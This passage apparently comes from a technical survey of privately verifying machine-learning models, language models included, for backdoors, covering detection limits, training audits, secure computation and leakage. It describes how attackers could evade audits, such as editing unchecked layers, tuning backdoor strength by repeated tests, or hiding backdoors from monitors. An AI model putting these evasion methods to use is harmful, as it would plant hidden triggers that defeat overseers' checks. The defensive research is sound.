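The results for language models are less complete. One method can hide a backdoor from a verifier who has the weights, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that Choudhary and colleagues call impractical. Another produces a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can trigger without the key, but Eggen and colleagues say this method does not make the model fully indistinguishable from a clean one.

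### A correct inspection with the wrong verdict

The theorems apply to a detector inside an enclave, a scan of encrypted weights and a zero-knowledge proof of a test result, because each computes some efficient function of the model. If a detector flags 1% of honestly trained models, it will flag only about 1% of models with an undetectable backdoor. A private inspection could therefore run correctly, leak nothing and still pass nearly all of these models. Giving up privacy would not help, because the stronger theorems hold even when the verifier has the weights.

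Formal certificates, such as those of SecureCROWN, remain true but may become impossible to get. If the attacker's changes fall within the limits the certificate covers, a sound method can't certify the backdoored model. Because the method can't distinguish that model from an honest one, it must nearly always return "unknown" for the honest model too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

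Inspection is still useful against ordinary backdoors, many of which existing detectors find. The theorems matter most when the party that trained the model may be a skilled attacker. In that case, a verifier can try to remove a backdoor without finding it, stop the model from responding to certain signals, or check how the trainer made the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see. The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping around at 100, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 12 and 30 reliably, a user can pick a random number, such as 71, and ask three other questions:

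- 12 + 71 = 83
- 30 − 71 = −41, which wraps to 59
- 83 + 59 = 142, which wraps to 42

The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. If the user repeats this with many random numbers and takes the most common result, that result is almost certainly right. Corrupting the answer to 12 + 30 would not help an attacker, because the user almost never asks that question.

The paper guarantees that the repaired model, or its answer to a particular input, is essentially the same as one from a clean source that the defender chose without looking at the suspect model. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The guarantee's other conditions concern the task.

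| The correct answers are close to | Inputs | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| A function whose Fourier coefficients are all either zero or fairly large, such as a shallow decision tree | Uniformly random bits | A complete clean model |
| A linear function of n numbers | Uniformly random points in a bounded convex region | A clean answer for one input |
| A polynomial | Random points from a known distribution | A clean answer for one input |

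In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input x* and extrapolates from the model's answers at those points to estimate the value at x*. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed, so the model is very likely to be right about both. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries does not depend on n, and this step needs no labelled data, whereas training a new linear model would take at least on the order of n examples.

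However, extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic version, if each input has n numbers, the suspect's error on most inputs has to be about 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, or 2,000 times smaller when n is 100. A refined version reduces this growth somewhat and stops the attacker from pushing the answers consistently in one direction, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d.

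All these methods need only queries, so the model's owner can keep the weights secret. The methods may not hide the user's input, however. An owner who answers the queries and can tell which ones belong together can find x* from a few pairs, because the lines through those pairs cross at x*.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows whether tasks such as recognising photographs or writing text meet conditions like these. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no such defence can work for every task, and describe their results as preliminary evidence for the approach.

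Simpler ways of removing backdoors have no such guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some settings but did not do so reliably. The 2022 paper also showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent.

### Confining an adapter to what a monitor can see

ServeGuard, the September 2026 system, also avoids the limits set by the theorems, but in a different way. In it, a publisher proves that an adapter does not respond to signals a safety monitor cannot detect. Dahlem and Vieira point out that a publisher can prove that secret weights have a particular structure even if nobody can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. In ServeGuard that structure is A = CM, as described earlier, where M is the monitor's public matrix.

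The certificate covers the adapter's changes to the value path of the attention layers, which determines what information those layers pass on. The verifier can compute M from the public base model, so a publisher cannot choose a monitor with a large blind spot. A false certificate passes the algebraic check with probability about 2⁻¹³⁰.

Because A and C stay secret while B is public, competitors can see what kinds of change the adapter can make to a layer's output, but not which inputs cause them.

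The certificate does not cover the base model, but anyone can calculate how strongly that model responds to signals the monitor misses, and a better monitor can reduce this exposure. In Dahlem and Vieira's tests, the remaining exposure varied by orders of magnitude between monitors, and only a monitor designed around the value path reduced it to zero. The adapters recovered 98% to 99% of their normal performance with every monitor tested, so the better protection barely reduced it.

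When a customer loads the adapter, another check confirms that it matches the certificate. This does not protect against a compromised server. An attacker could also use a method like that of Choudhary and colleagues to hide a backdoor among the signals the monitor can see, and still obtain a valid certificate.

### Re-running one training step at a time

The remaining approach is to check how the trainer made the model. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor follows the training as it happens.

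1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights Wₜ.
2. The trainer performs one training step and reports the new weights, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds.
3. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layer or last few layers.
4. The auditor compares those layers with the trainer's and accepts the step if the distance between them is below a threshold.

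Honest runs can differ slightly, so the auditor sets the threshold by repeating honest training several times. If the trainer used a poisoned batch but reported a clean one, the distance should be larger.

Updating only the last layers saves time because the auditor can skip most of the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. The backward pass usually takes about two-thirds of a training step, which fits the paper's finding that checking was up to three times faster than training. An auditor who checked every step would still need at least roughly a third of the trainer's computation.

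Seddik and colleagues tested the protocol on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters while fine-tuning them. For three of the models, the last layer shifted noticeably when the trainer secretly poisoned about 10% of a batch. For Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only at 50%, but checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts. This sensitivity is useful because, for a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, poisoning 10% of a batch produced backdoor accuracy of 16% to 56%, and poisoning 25% produced 69% to 88%. The protocol also detected when the trainer secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps. The paper reports distances, but not how often an auditor would catch an attack or accuse an honest trainer.

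The comparison also leaves the earlier layers unchecked, so the trainer might easily cheat by performing an honest step and then editing only those layers to plant a backdoor. The last layers would still match the auditor's, and the auditor would start the next step from the edited checkpoint. Seddik and colleagues did not test this attack. An auditor could guard against it by repeating some randomly chosen steps in full.

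The protocol gives the trainer no privacy, because the auditor needs the data, the training recipe and the checkpoints before and after each step. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, which would be expensive for a large model.

### Sending the same work to several companies

A customer who pays a cloud company to train a model usually can't afford to repeat the training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, suggest having other cloud companies do the checking. One company trains the whole model. At random points, the customer sends the current checkpoint to the others and asks every company, including the first, to perform the next k steps.

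The honest companies should return models that behave almost identically, while each malicious company should return one that behaves differently. The customer measures how differently each pair of models responds to partly hidden reference images, then looks for the tightest cluster of distances, which should come from pairs of honest companies. A statistical test shows whether the main company's model fits that cluster.

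In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly. Its one error was flagging an honest server as malicious. The experiments used image classifiers, and the attacks included several that existing detectors miss. In a smaller test on a language model that classifies news articles, the method classified all five servers correctly. It does not yet work for models that generate text, because the distance measure applies only to classifiers.

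Two groups of attackers who knew the method also failed. They trained a clean model alongside the backdoored one and tried to make the two behave alike on the images used for the comparison. Even knowing which images would be used helped them very little. Comparing the weights directly would have been less safe, since attackers could fool that comparison with a low learning rate.

The cost depends on how much of the training the customer repeats. With n companies and m checks of k steps each, the extra work is

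m · k · (n − 1) training steps,

plus the time needed to compare the models. If the whole training takes T steps, an attacker who tampers with a single step has a chance of mk/T of doing so during a check. Covering half the steps with five companies would therefore add twice the cost of the original training. With 16 companies, it would add seven and a half times the cost. A real attacker would probably have to tamper with many steps, because models tend to forget a backdoor during later honest training, so fewer checks may be enough.

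The standard test needs about six honest companies, although a less well-founded version worked with five companies in total. The standard test also assumes that the malicious companies do not work together or plant the same backdoor. If enough of them did, their models could form their own cluster.

This is worse for secrecy than using a single auditor, because every company that takes part in a check receives the training data, the settings and a checkpoint. A hospital that was reluctant to give its records to one cloud company would now have to give them to several.

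### The random numbers need checking too

Repeating the training steps does not expose a backdoor if the trainer planted it by tampering with the model's random starting weights, because the trainer can then carry out every later step correctly. The 2022 attacks on verifiers with full access work this way, and so does the attack by Bogdanov and colleagues.

In the method of Jia and colleagues, the customer chooses the starting weights, which blocks such attacks if the customer chooses them properly. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, the trainer reports the seeds, so the auditor would need to add a rule about where they come from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three options: the verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they are random, or several servers can generate them together. The trainer and verifier can also generate them without other parties. The trainer commits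 to a number before the verifier announces another, and they use the sum, which neither side can control, as the seed for a standard random-number generator.

Jia and colleagues cite an attack that plants a backdoor by reordering clean training examples without changing any of them. The seed should therefore determine the order of the data as well as the starting weights.

### Checking training without seeing it

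Secure multi-party computation could let a customer outsource training without showing the data to the trainer. *GuardianMPC* (Hashemi, Forte and Ganji, 2025) hides both the training data and the weights from the trainer. It uses garbled circuits, which FLAME's two servers also use for clustering, and adds protection against malicious parties. One party prepares many more garbled components than the computation needs and commits to their contents. The other party opens and checks a random selection before using the rest. With typical settings, the chance of missing an incorrect circuit is about 2⁻⁴⁰.

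Hashemi and colleagues used the system to train a small network on MNIST digits for 15 passes through the data. The network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each and about 118,000 weights. The online part took 875 seconds, compared with 4,240 seconds for SecureML, an earlier system. The final accuracy was the same as with ordinary training.

Most of the work happens before the online part begins. Preparation took 1.26 times as long as SecureML's, and the total time was 1.25 times as long, even though the online part was almost an hour shorter. These figures imply that preparation took days, at least three by a rough calculation. A language model with eight billion parameters has almost 70,000 times as many weights as the model tested, so this method is far from practical at that size.

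The paper's claim to prevent backdoors is also too broad. Secure computation forces the provider to follow the agreed procedure and keep using the same inputs, but it does not show that those inputs are harmless. The provider's inputs include the weights, and if the provider starts with backdoored weights or tampered random numbers, the protocol will process them correctly. The same applies when the provider supplies a finished model and the customer only runs it under encryption.

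Zero-knowledge proofs suit the opposite case, in which the trainer owns the data and wants to hide it from the verifier. The trainer commits to the dataset and to every checkpoint, then proves that each checkpoint follows from the previous one. For plain gradient descent, the statement to prove is

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ; dₜ),

where dₜ is the batch, L measures the model's error on it and η is the learning rate. The verifier sees the commitments and the proofs but neither the data nor the weights. Because the proof uses exact arithmetic, the verifier would not need a tolerance for small differences or a copy of the trainer's hardware.

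ZkAudit, the audit system described earlier, already proves training in this way for small models. Hashemi and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs too slow for wider use, but proofs for running a model have become much faster since they wrote. If proving a training step slows it down as much as Sable's proofs slow down a forward pass, proving an entire training run would cost 40 to 50 times as much as the training itself. For a $10 million run, that would be more than $400 million. Sable's proofs do not hide the weights completely, and proofs that do could cost more.

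A verifier could reduce this by choosing a random sample of steps after the trainer has committed to all the checkpoints. Proving 1% of the steps would add roughly 40% to 50% to the cost of training. It would have only a 1% chance of catching someone who had tampered with a single step, but about a 99% chance of catching someone who had tampered with 500. (These are estimates, not measurements.)

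Running the training in an enclave would add much less overhead. Jia and colleagues reject enclaves because they consider the overhead too high, but the H100 measurements mentioned earlier suggest only a modest loss of speed. The loss may differ between training and running a model, and the parties would again have to trust the hardware and whoever guards it.

### An honest record of training on poisoned data

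A perfect record of training shows only that the trainer followed the declared recipe. If the declared data already contains poisoned examples, following the recipe creates the backdoor. An auditor using Proof-of-Training-Steps would repeat a step on the poisoned batch, get the same weights as the trainer and accept them. Hashemi and colleagues explicitly exclude data poisoning from what GuardianMPC protects against.

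The poisoned data could have come from a website or a supplier rather than the trainer. Hiding the dataset makes the problem worse because outsiders can't search it for poisoned examples.

A verifier could run a poison detector on the committed data inside the same private computation. Goldwasser and colleagues expect methods such as spectral signatures to make it hard for poisoned data to escape detection completely. But Jia and colleagues point out that some newer attacks, such as Adaptive Blend, evade these methods by making the model process poisoned and clean examples in similar ways.

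Checking the training is still worthwhile because it can force an attacker to rely on poisoned data, which limits the backdoors they can plant. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for the defender to learn.

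In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker. The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. A training check could rule out the first two attacks, but only inspecting the data could address the third.

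The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, which a verifier inspecting a new model rarely has. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule behind a known backdoor, not discovering that one exists. It would be more useful after an attack, when a company could collect triggered inputs from its logs, recover the rule and block triggers the attacker had not yet used.

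## The cases compared: cost, trust and remaining leaks

Seven systems represent the main ways to check a model privately. The first table lists what each one checks, what it hides and whom its users must trust.

| System | What it checks | What it hides | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: two-server FLAME | Clients' updates in federated learning | Each update, from both servers | The servers, not to collude or cheat; most clients |
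| Nguyen and Thai: client proofs | Each client's update | Each update, from the server | The server, to follow the protocol |
| Song and colleagues: SecureCROWN | A finished model's robustness | Weights from the data owner; image from the model owner | Both owners, to follow the protocol; the dealer |
| Rieger and colleagues: CrowdGuard | Clients' models, on other clients' data | Models from the operator and other clients; data from everyone else | The enclaves' manufacturers; most clients |
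| zkLLMPoT | A language model's score on chosen inputs | Weights, from the auditor | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound |
| Schnabl and colleagues: Attestable Audits | A language model's benchmark scores | Weights from the auditor; test from the provider | AWS, which makes and runs the enclaves |
| OpenMined: Gemini pilot | Harmful replies | Weights from the evaluators; prompts from Google | Intel, Nvidia and Google |

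The second table gives the largest model tested, the cost, and what each system reveals even when everything works as intended.

| System | Largest model | Measured cost | Revealed by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-server FLAME | 20 million parameters, 100 clients | 6.1 hours and 10.2 TB per training round | Averaged model; list of rejected clients |
| Client proofs | Three-layer digit classifier | 7 minutes per client, at a 3% chance of cheating | Sum of the updates; whose proof failed |
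| SecureCROWN | Just under 1 million weights | 151–200 seconds, 604 MB and 31 GB of preprocessing per query | Certified margin; architecture |
| CrowdGuard | CIFAR-10 image classifier | 29.5 seconds to inspect 20 models | Averaged model |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds to build a proof | Score; test inputs, to the owner |
| Attestable Audits | Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | One overall score; hashes of the model and test |
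| Gemini pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed | Not measured | Full replies, to the evaluator |

None of the seven systems privately scans a language model for backdoors. Those that look for backdoors ran only on small models, and those that handled language models ran ordinary tests. An enclave could run such a scan with little extra computation.

The resources these methods need are hard to compare directly, because running a training round, certifying one image and processing 100,000 tokens are different amounts of work. Still, cryptography alone has hidden both sides' secrets only for small models, while enclaves have done so for language models.

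All seven systems hide a computation but release its result. Even the perfectly trusted third party that cryptographers use as their standard would release the result. Someone who collects enough results may be able to work out secrets that the protocol itself never reveals.

### How many answers it takes to copy a model

If a model's weights contain B bits of information and each answer contains at most r bits, recovering the weights exactly takes at least B/r answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, gives a similar bound for ReLU networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons. An attacker who sees only the predicted labels needs at least on the order of dh queries. Under certain assumptions about the weights, an attacker who sees gradients needs only on the order of h log h. For a network with 784 inputs and 256 hidden neurons,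 ignoring constant factors, that is about 200,000 queries with labels and about 2,000 with gradients.

A useful copy takes far fewer queries. In one experiment listed in the survey, a copy of an MNIST classifier reached 95% accuracy after 1,000 label queries or 10 gradient queries. If a verifier uses trigger inversion, the gradients should therefore stay inside the protected computation.

Numerical scores reveal more about a model than labels do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work from 2016 that copied linear models and decision trees from commercial prediction services, using outputs such as confidence values. For a linear model with d inputs, each exact score gives one equation in d + 1 unknowns, so 785 scores are enough to copy a linear digit classifier that takes 784 inputs and returns one score.

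Deep networks are harder to copy, but attacks on them are improving. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) targets a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. An earlier attack could not recover any layer beyond the third, even with perfect copies of the preceding layers. Given the same copies, the new attack recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer. Attacking the whole network took about 374 million queries and 11 hours.

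Such attacks matter for SecureCROWN because the data owner chooses the size of the permitted change, ε, in secret. If ε is almost zero, the worst case is the same as the ordinary case, and the margin is simply the model's score for one class minus its score for another. A curious data owner could therefore use the certifier as a prediction service that returns precise numbers. The main obstacle is cost. At 0.1 seconds per query, the best time for the smallest network, 374 million queries would take more than a year and use about 15 petabytes of preprocessing data. SecureCROWN's limited numerical precision might also defeat the attack. (Nobody has tried it.)

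Song and colleagues could prevent most of this leak with little extra work, because their protocol already includes a way to test the sign of a hidden number. The two owners could run that test on the margin and open only the result, so that the data owner would see "robust" or "unknown" instead of a number. For the patch check with 6,084 queries, they could also combine all the results and open only the combined one. The margins contain up to 389,376 bits, the separate verdicts 6,084 and a combined verdict one. But after a combined "unknown", the verifier would not know which positions to retry with another image.

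Next-token scores, which BAIT needs, can also reveal part of a language model's design. The model computes these scores by multiplying an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix. The resulting lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions, however large the vocabulary, so an attacker who collects slightly more than h lists can work out h. For Llama-3-8B, h is 4,096, while the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

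Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could deal with this risk, or that software might detect the systematic queries such attacks need. In a private audit, the owner can't see the queries, so the detection software would have to run inside the enclave, as part of the code that both sides approve.

### Triggers that reveal the model or its training data

A detector that reports a suspected trigger reveals more than one that returns only yes or no. Trigger inversion produces what explainability researchers call a counterfactual, an input altered to get a different answer. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that a few targeted queries can recover a linear model exactly.

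Suppose a model answers yes when w·x + b is positive. The shortest path from an input x to the boundary between yes and no runs parallel to w. If the counterfactual x′ is the point where this path meets the boundary, an attacker who knows x and x′ can work out the direction of w and, because w·x′ + b = 0, the value of b on the same scale. If the counterfactual lies past the boundary, the attacker needs extra queries to find the boundary. A backdoor trigger reveals much less, because it has to work on many images and real networks are not linear.

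The trigger may also resemble the training data. In a face-recognition model, each label is a person, so the pattern that pushes images most strongly towards a label may look like that person's face. The risk is more direct with Microsoft's scanner, which works by extracting memorised training text. If a clean model has memorised a patient's letter, the scanner might list a sentence from the letter as a possible trigger.

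A yes-or-no verdict avoids this leak. If the owner needs the trigger to repair the model, the detector could send it to the owner alone, which is reasonable if the owner already has the training data. This would not suit federated learning, where the clients want to hide their data from the owner too.

### When a rejection exposes a client

In federated learning, the verdict may concern a particular person or institution. FLAME's servers learn which clients the clustering rejected, and Nguyen and Thai's server can see whose proof failed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a server can link what it infers to a specific client, whereas the shared model mixes everyone's contributions. Repeated rejections can therefore single out a client as having unusual data.

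The servers could avoid learning the list at little extra cost. They would keep each decision in shares, as a hidden 1 or 0, and multiply every update by its decision before adding them up. For 100 clients and 20 million parameters, this takes two billion multiplications, about 2% of the 99 billion that the cosine distances already need. The servers would also have to clip all 100 updates instead of only the 51 accepted ones. (These are estimates, not measurements.)

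CrowdGuard combines the votes inside an enclave, so the server's operator doesn't see them. Rieger and colleagues took this precaution partly because a malicious server could send clients fake models and use their votes to learn about their data. For example, the server could change how a model processes X-rays of one rare disease. Only clients that have such X-rays would notice the difference and vote against the model.

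A malicious client could still try something similar by submitting such a model as its own update and checking whether the next shared model seems to include it. This would reveal at most the clients' collective decision, not how any one of them voted.

### Architecture, timing and message sizes

SecureCROWN's dealer has to know the number and width of the layers to prepare the right data. An owner could disguise them by adding dummy layers and neurons, but making the three-layer network with 256 neurons per layer look like the seven-layer one would increase the online traffic from 32 MB to 239 MB per query. Song and colleagues mention a newer system, ObliviGate, that hides the architecture when a model makes ordinary predictions, but it does not compute certificates.

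A model's architecture may leak even if the protocol doesn't disclose it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attackers who train a second model to infer a network's architecture and training settings from its responses to carefully chosen queries.

A computation can also leak secrets through the time it takes. SecureCROWN largely avoids this, because every neuron goes through the same steps whatever its values. But many backdoor detectors have this problem. For example, a trigger search may stop as soon as it succeeds, so whoever runs the machine could guess the verdict from the running time. Encryption doesn't normally hide the length of a message either. Refusals are often shorter than full answers, so the size of an encrypted reply may reveal whether the model complied with a harmful request. The usual remedy is to pad messages to a fixed size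 and run every test for a fixed time, which wastes some computing power.

An attacker near the machine can also measure its power use. In noise-free conditions, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) needed measurements from about 5,000 inputs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier and roughly match its 84.45% accuracy.

### What an attacker learns from repeated verdicts

Google DeepMind (2026) presented its double-blind pilot as a way to stop developers from optimising models for a test in advance. But the verdicts gradually weaken this protection if an attacker can take the test repeatedly.

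Suppose an attacker can set a backdoor's strength anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the detector catches only backdoors above some unknown level. The attacker first tests a strength of 50%, then 25% or 75% depending on the verdict, and continues halving the range. After seven tests, the attacker knows to within one percentage point how strong a backdoor can be without being caught. A numerical score makes the search easier than a pass/fail verdict does, because the attacker can see whether a change helped even when the model still fails.

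Some attackers can get past a detector by luck alone. If it misses a particular kind of backdoor in 20% of training runs, an attacker who trains ten versions independently has an 89% chance that at least one will pass.

Knowing what the detector measures also helps an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier tested only on its true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. An owner who knows this can raise the score by making the classifier answer yes more often, which worsens its other results. Similarly, an attacker who works out that a detector looks for small triggers can use a large one.

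### Limiting the number of tests

The obvious remedy is to limit how many tests each side can run. To protect the weights, the limit should apply to each model, not each customer, because customers could pool their answers. To protect the detector, the limit should also count every version the provider submits, including failed ones.

In SecureCROWN, the dealer could enforce the limit. Each query uses up its own preprocessing data, so the dealer can simply stop supplying it.

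Enforcing a limit on the number of tests is harder in Attestable Audits, because Schnabl and colleagues designed the enclaves to start fresh and keep nothing in permanent storage. An enclave therefore has no record of how many tests other enclaves have run, and would have to check the public log before each test.

Their design also does not protect against attackers who block messages, so an operator could cut the connection before a bad result reached the log. If the enclave refused to start until the log had recorded the attempt, anyone could see that a test had started without producing a result.

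A strict limit can also hinder an honest verifier, because the patch check needs thousands of queries even if the verifier wants only one verdict. It therefore makes more sense to limit the information released than to limit computation. For example, if each score contains about 10 bits, allowing 100 scores limits the leak to about 1,000 bits.

### Adding noise to the verdict

Differential privacy can limit what a published score reveals about the test. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 secret prompts and publishes the share that produced suspicious replies. If the evaluator always divides by 500, adding or removing one prompt changes the score by at most 1/500.

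The standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density at x is

e^(−|x|/b) / (2b), where b = (largest change from one prompt) / ε.

With ε = 0.1, the scale b is 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. Removing one prompt shifts the distribution by at most 0.002, so the likelihood of any published score changes by a factor of at most e^(0.002/0.02) = e^0.1, or about 1.11. This satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

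The noise makes the published score less accurate. The published score is within about 6 percentage points of the true score 95% of the time, so a model with a published score of 3% could have a true score of zero. The verifier can still detect larger effects. If it flags any model with a published score above 10%, a model with a true score of zero has a 0.3% chance of being flagged, and a model with a true score of 30% has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of not being flagged.

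If the evaluator publishes ten such scores with fresh noise, the values of ε add up to 1. One prompt can then change the likelihood of any set of results by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7. If all ten scores come from the same model and prompts, a reader can remove much of the noise by averaging them. Keeping the total at 0.1 would require ε = 0.01 for each score, which would raise the noise scale to 0.2 and make a single score nearly useless. With 5,000 prompts instead of 500, the scale would return to 0.02.

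Fresh noise also gives a bad model another chance to pass. A model with a true score of 15% has about a 4% chance of getting a published score below 10%, but over ten attempts its chance of passing at least once is 34%. The evaluator should therefore save the first noisy score and return it whenever someone repeats the same test on the same model. Reusing the saved score also uses no more of the privacy budget.

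The guarantee protects each prompt individually, but not the subject of the test. If 20 of the prompts concern the same suspected trigger, removing all of them could change the likelihood of a result by a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4, so an observer might guess that the evaluator was interested in that trigger.

The same calculation can protect training records if a detector checks each record separately and publishes the share it flags. It does not work directly for methods such as spectral signatures, which compare records with each other, because removing one record might change the decision on many others. Adding noise to a finished model's score doesn't protect the training records either, since one record could in principle affect the model's answers to many prompts.

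### Why a noisy score does not protect the weights

Changing one prompt barely affects the score, but changing the weights can move it from 0 to 1. Hiding the weights at ε = 0.1 would therefore require noise with a scale of 1/0.1 = 10, which would overwhelm a score between 0 and 1.

A useful verdict has to depend on the model's weights, so it reveals something about them whatever form of noise is used. If a check hid the whole model at ε = 0.1, each verdict would have to be almost equally likely for any two models. A check that flagged 1% of clean models could then flag at most about 1.1% of backdoored ones.

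Noise can still slow down an attacker trying to copy the model. An exact score on 500 prompts has 501 possible values and can reveal up to about 9 bits. Noise of scale 0.02 reduces this to between three and four bits, by a rough calculation. The attacker would then need more queries, so noise works best with a query limit.

Nguyen and Thai point out that in federated learning, differential privacy hides whether a record is in the data but does not hide a client's model from the server. FLAME adds noise to the weights instead of a verdict, but this doesn't hide the weights either.

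### Which combinations help

In secure computation, the owner may enter a different model from the one in use. A commitment can fix this weakness. Pedersen commitments, which Nguyen and Thai use for updates, would suit SecureCROWN because multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values.

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment to each weight.
2. The owner splits each weight into two shares, publishes a commitment to the share it keeps, and sends the other share to the data owner, along with the random number needed to commit to it.
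3. The data owner computes a commitment to the share it received, multiplies the two commitments and checks that the product matches the published one.

SecureCROWN's arithmetic would need some adaptation because it uses a different modulus from Pedersen commitments. The protocol would also need malicious security, because otherwise the owner could commit to one share and compute with another. Even then, the margin would leak information about the weights unless the parties revealed only its sign. The commitment would be useful only if someone compared it with the deployed model.

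When an enclave runs the test and publishes a noisy verdict, the enclave hides the model and the prompts during the test, and the noise limits what the published score reveals about any one prompt. The enclave should add the noise itself, because an evaluator or owner could choose a convenient value, while attestation lets both sides confirm that the enclave runs a program that draws it at random. The noise does not help if someone breaks into the enclave, as researchers have done with Intel and AMD hardware, because the prompts are there in readable form. Repeated scores also still reveal information about the weights.

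Generating a zero-knowledge proof inside the enclave would hide the test from the owner and limit the damage from such a break-in. The attacker could still read the prompts and the weights, but could not forge a proof of a false score.

This combination would be slow, but not too slow for an audit. At FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens per second, proving a scan of ten million tokens would take about 25 hours on one H100, plus the enclave's overhead. If the published score included noise, the proof would also have to show that the program drew the noise correctly, because otherwise an attacker could choose the noise.
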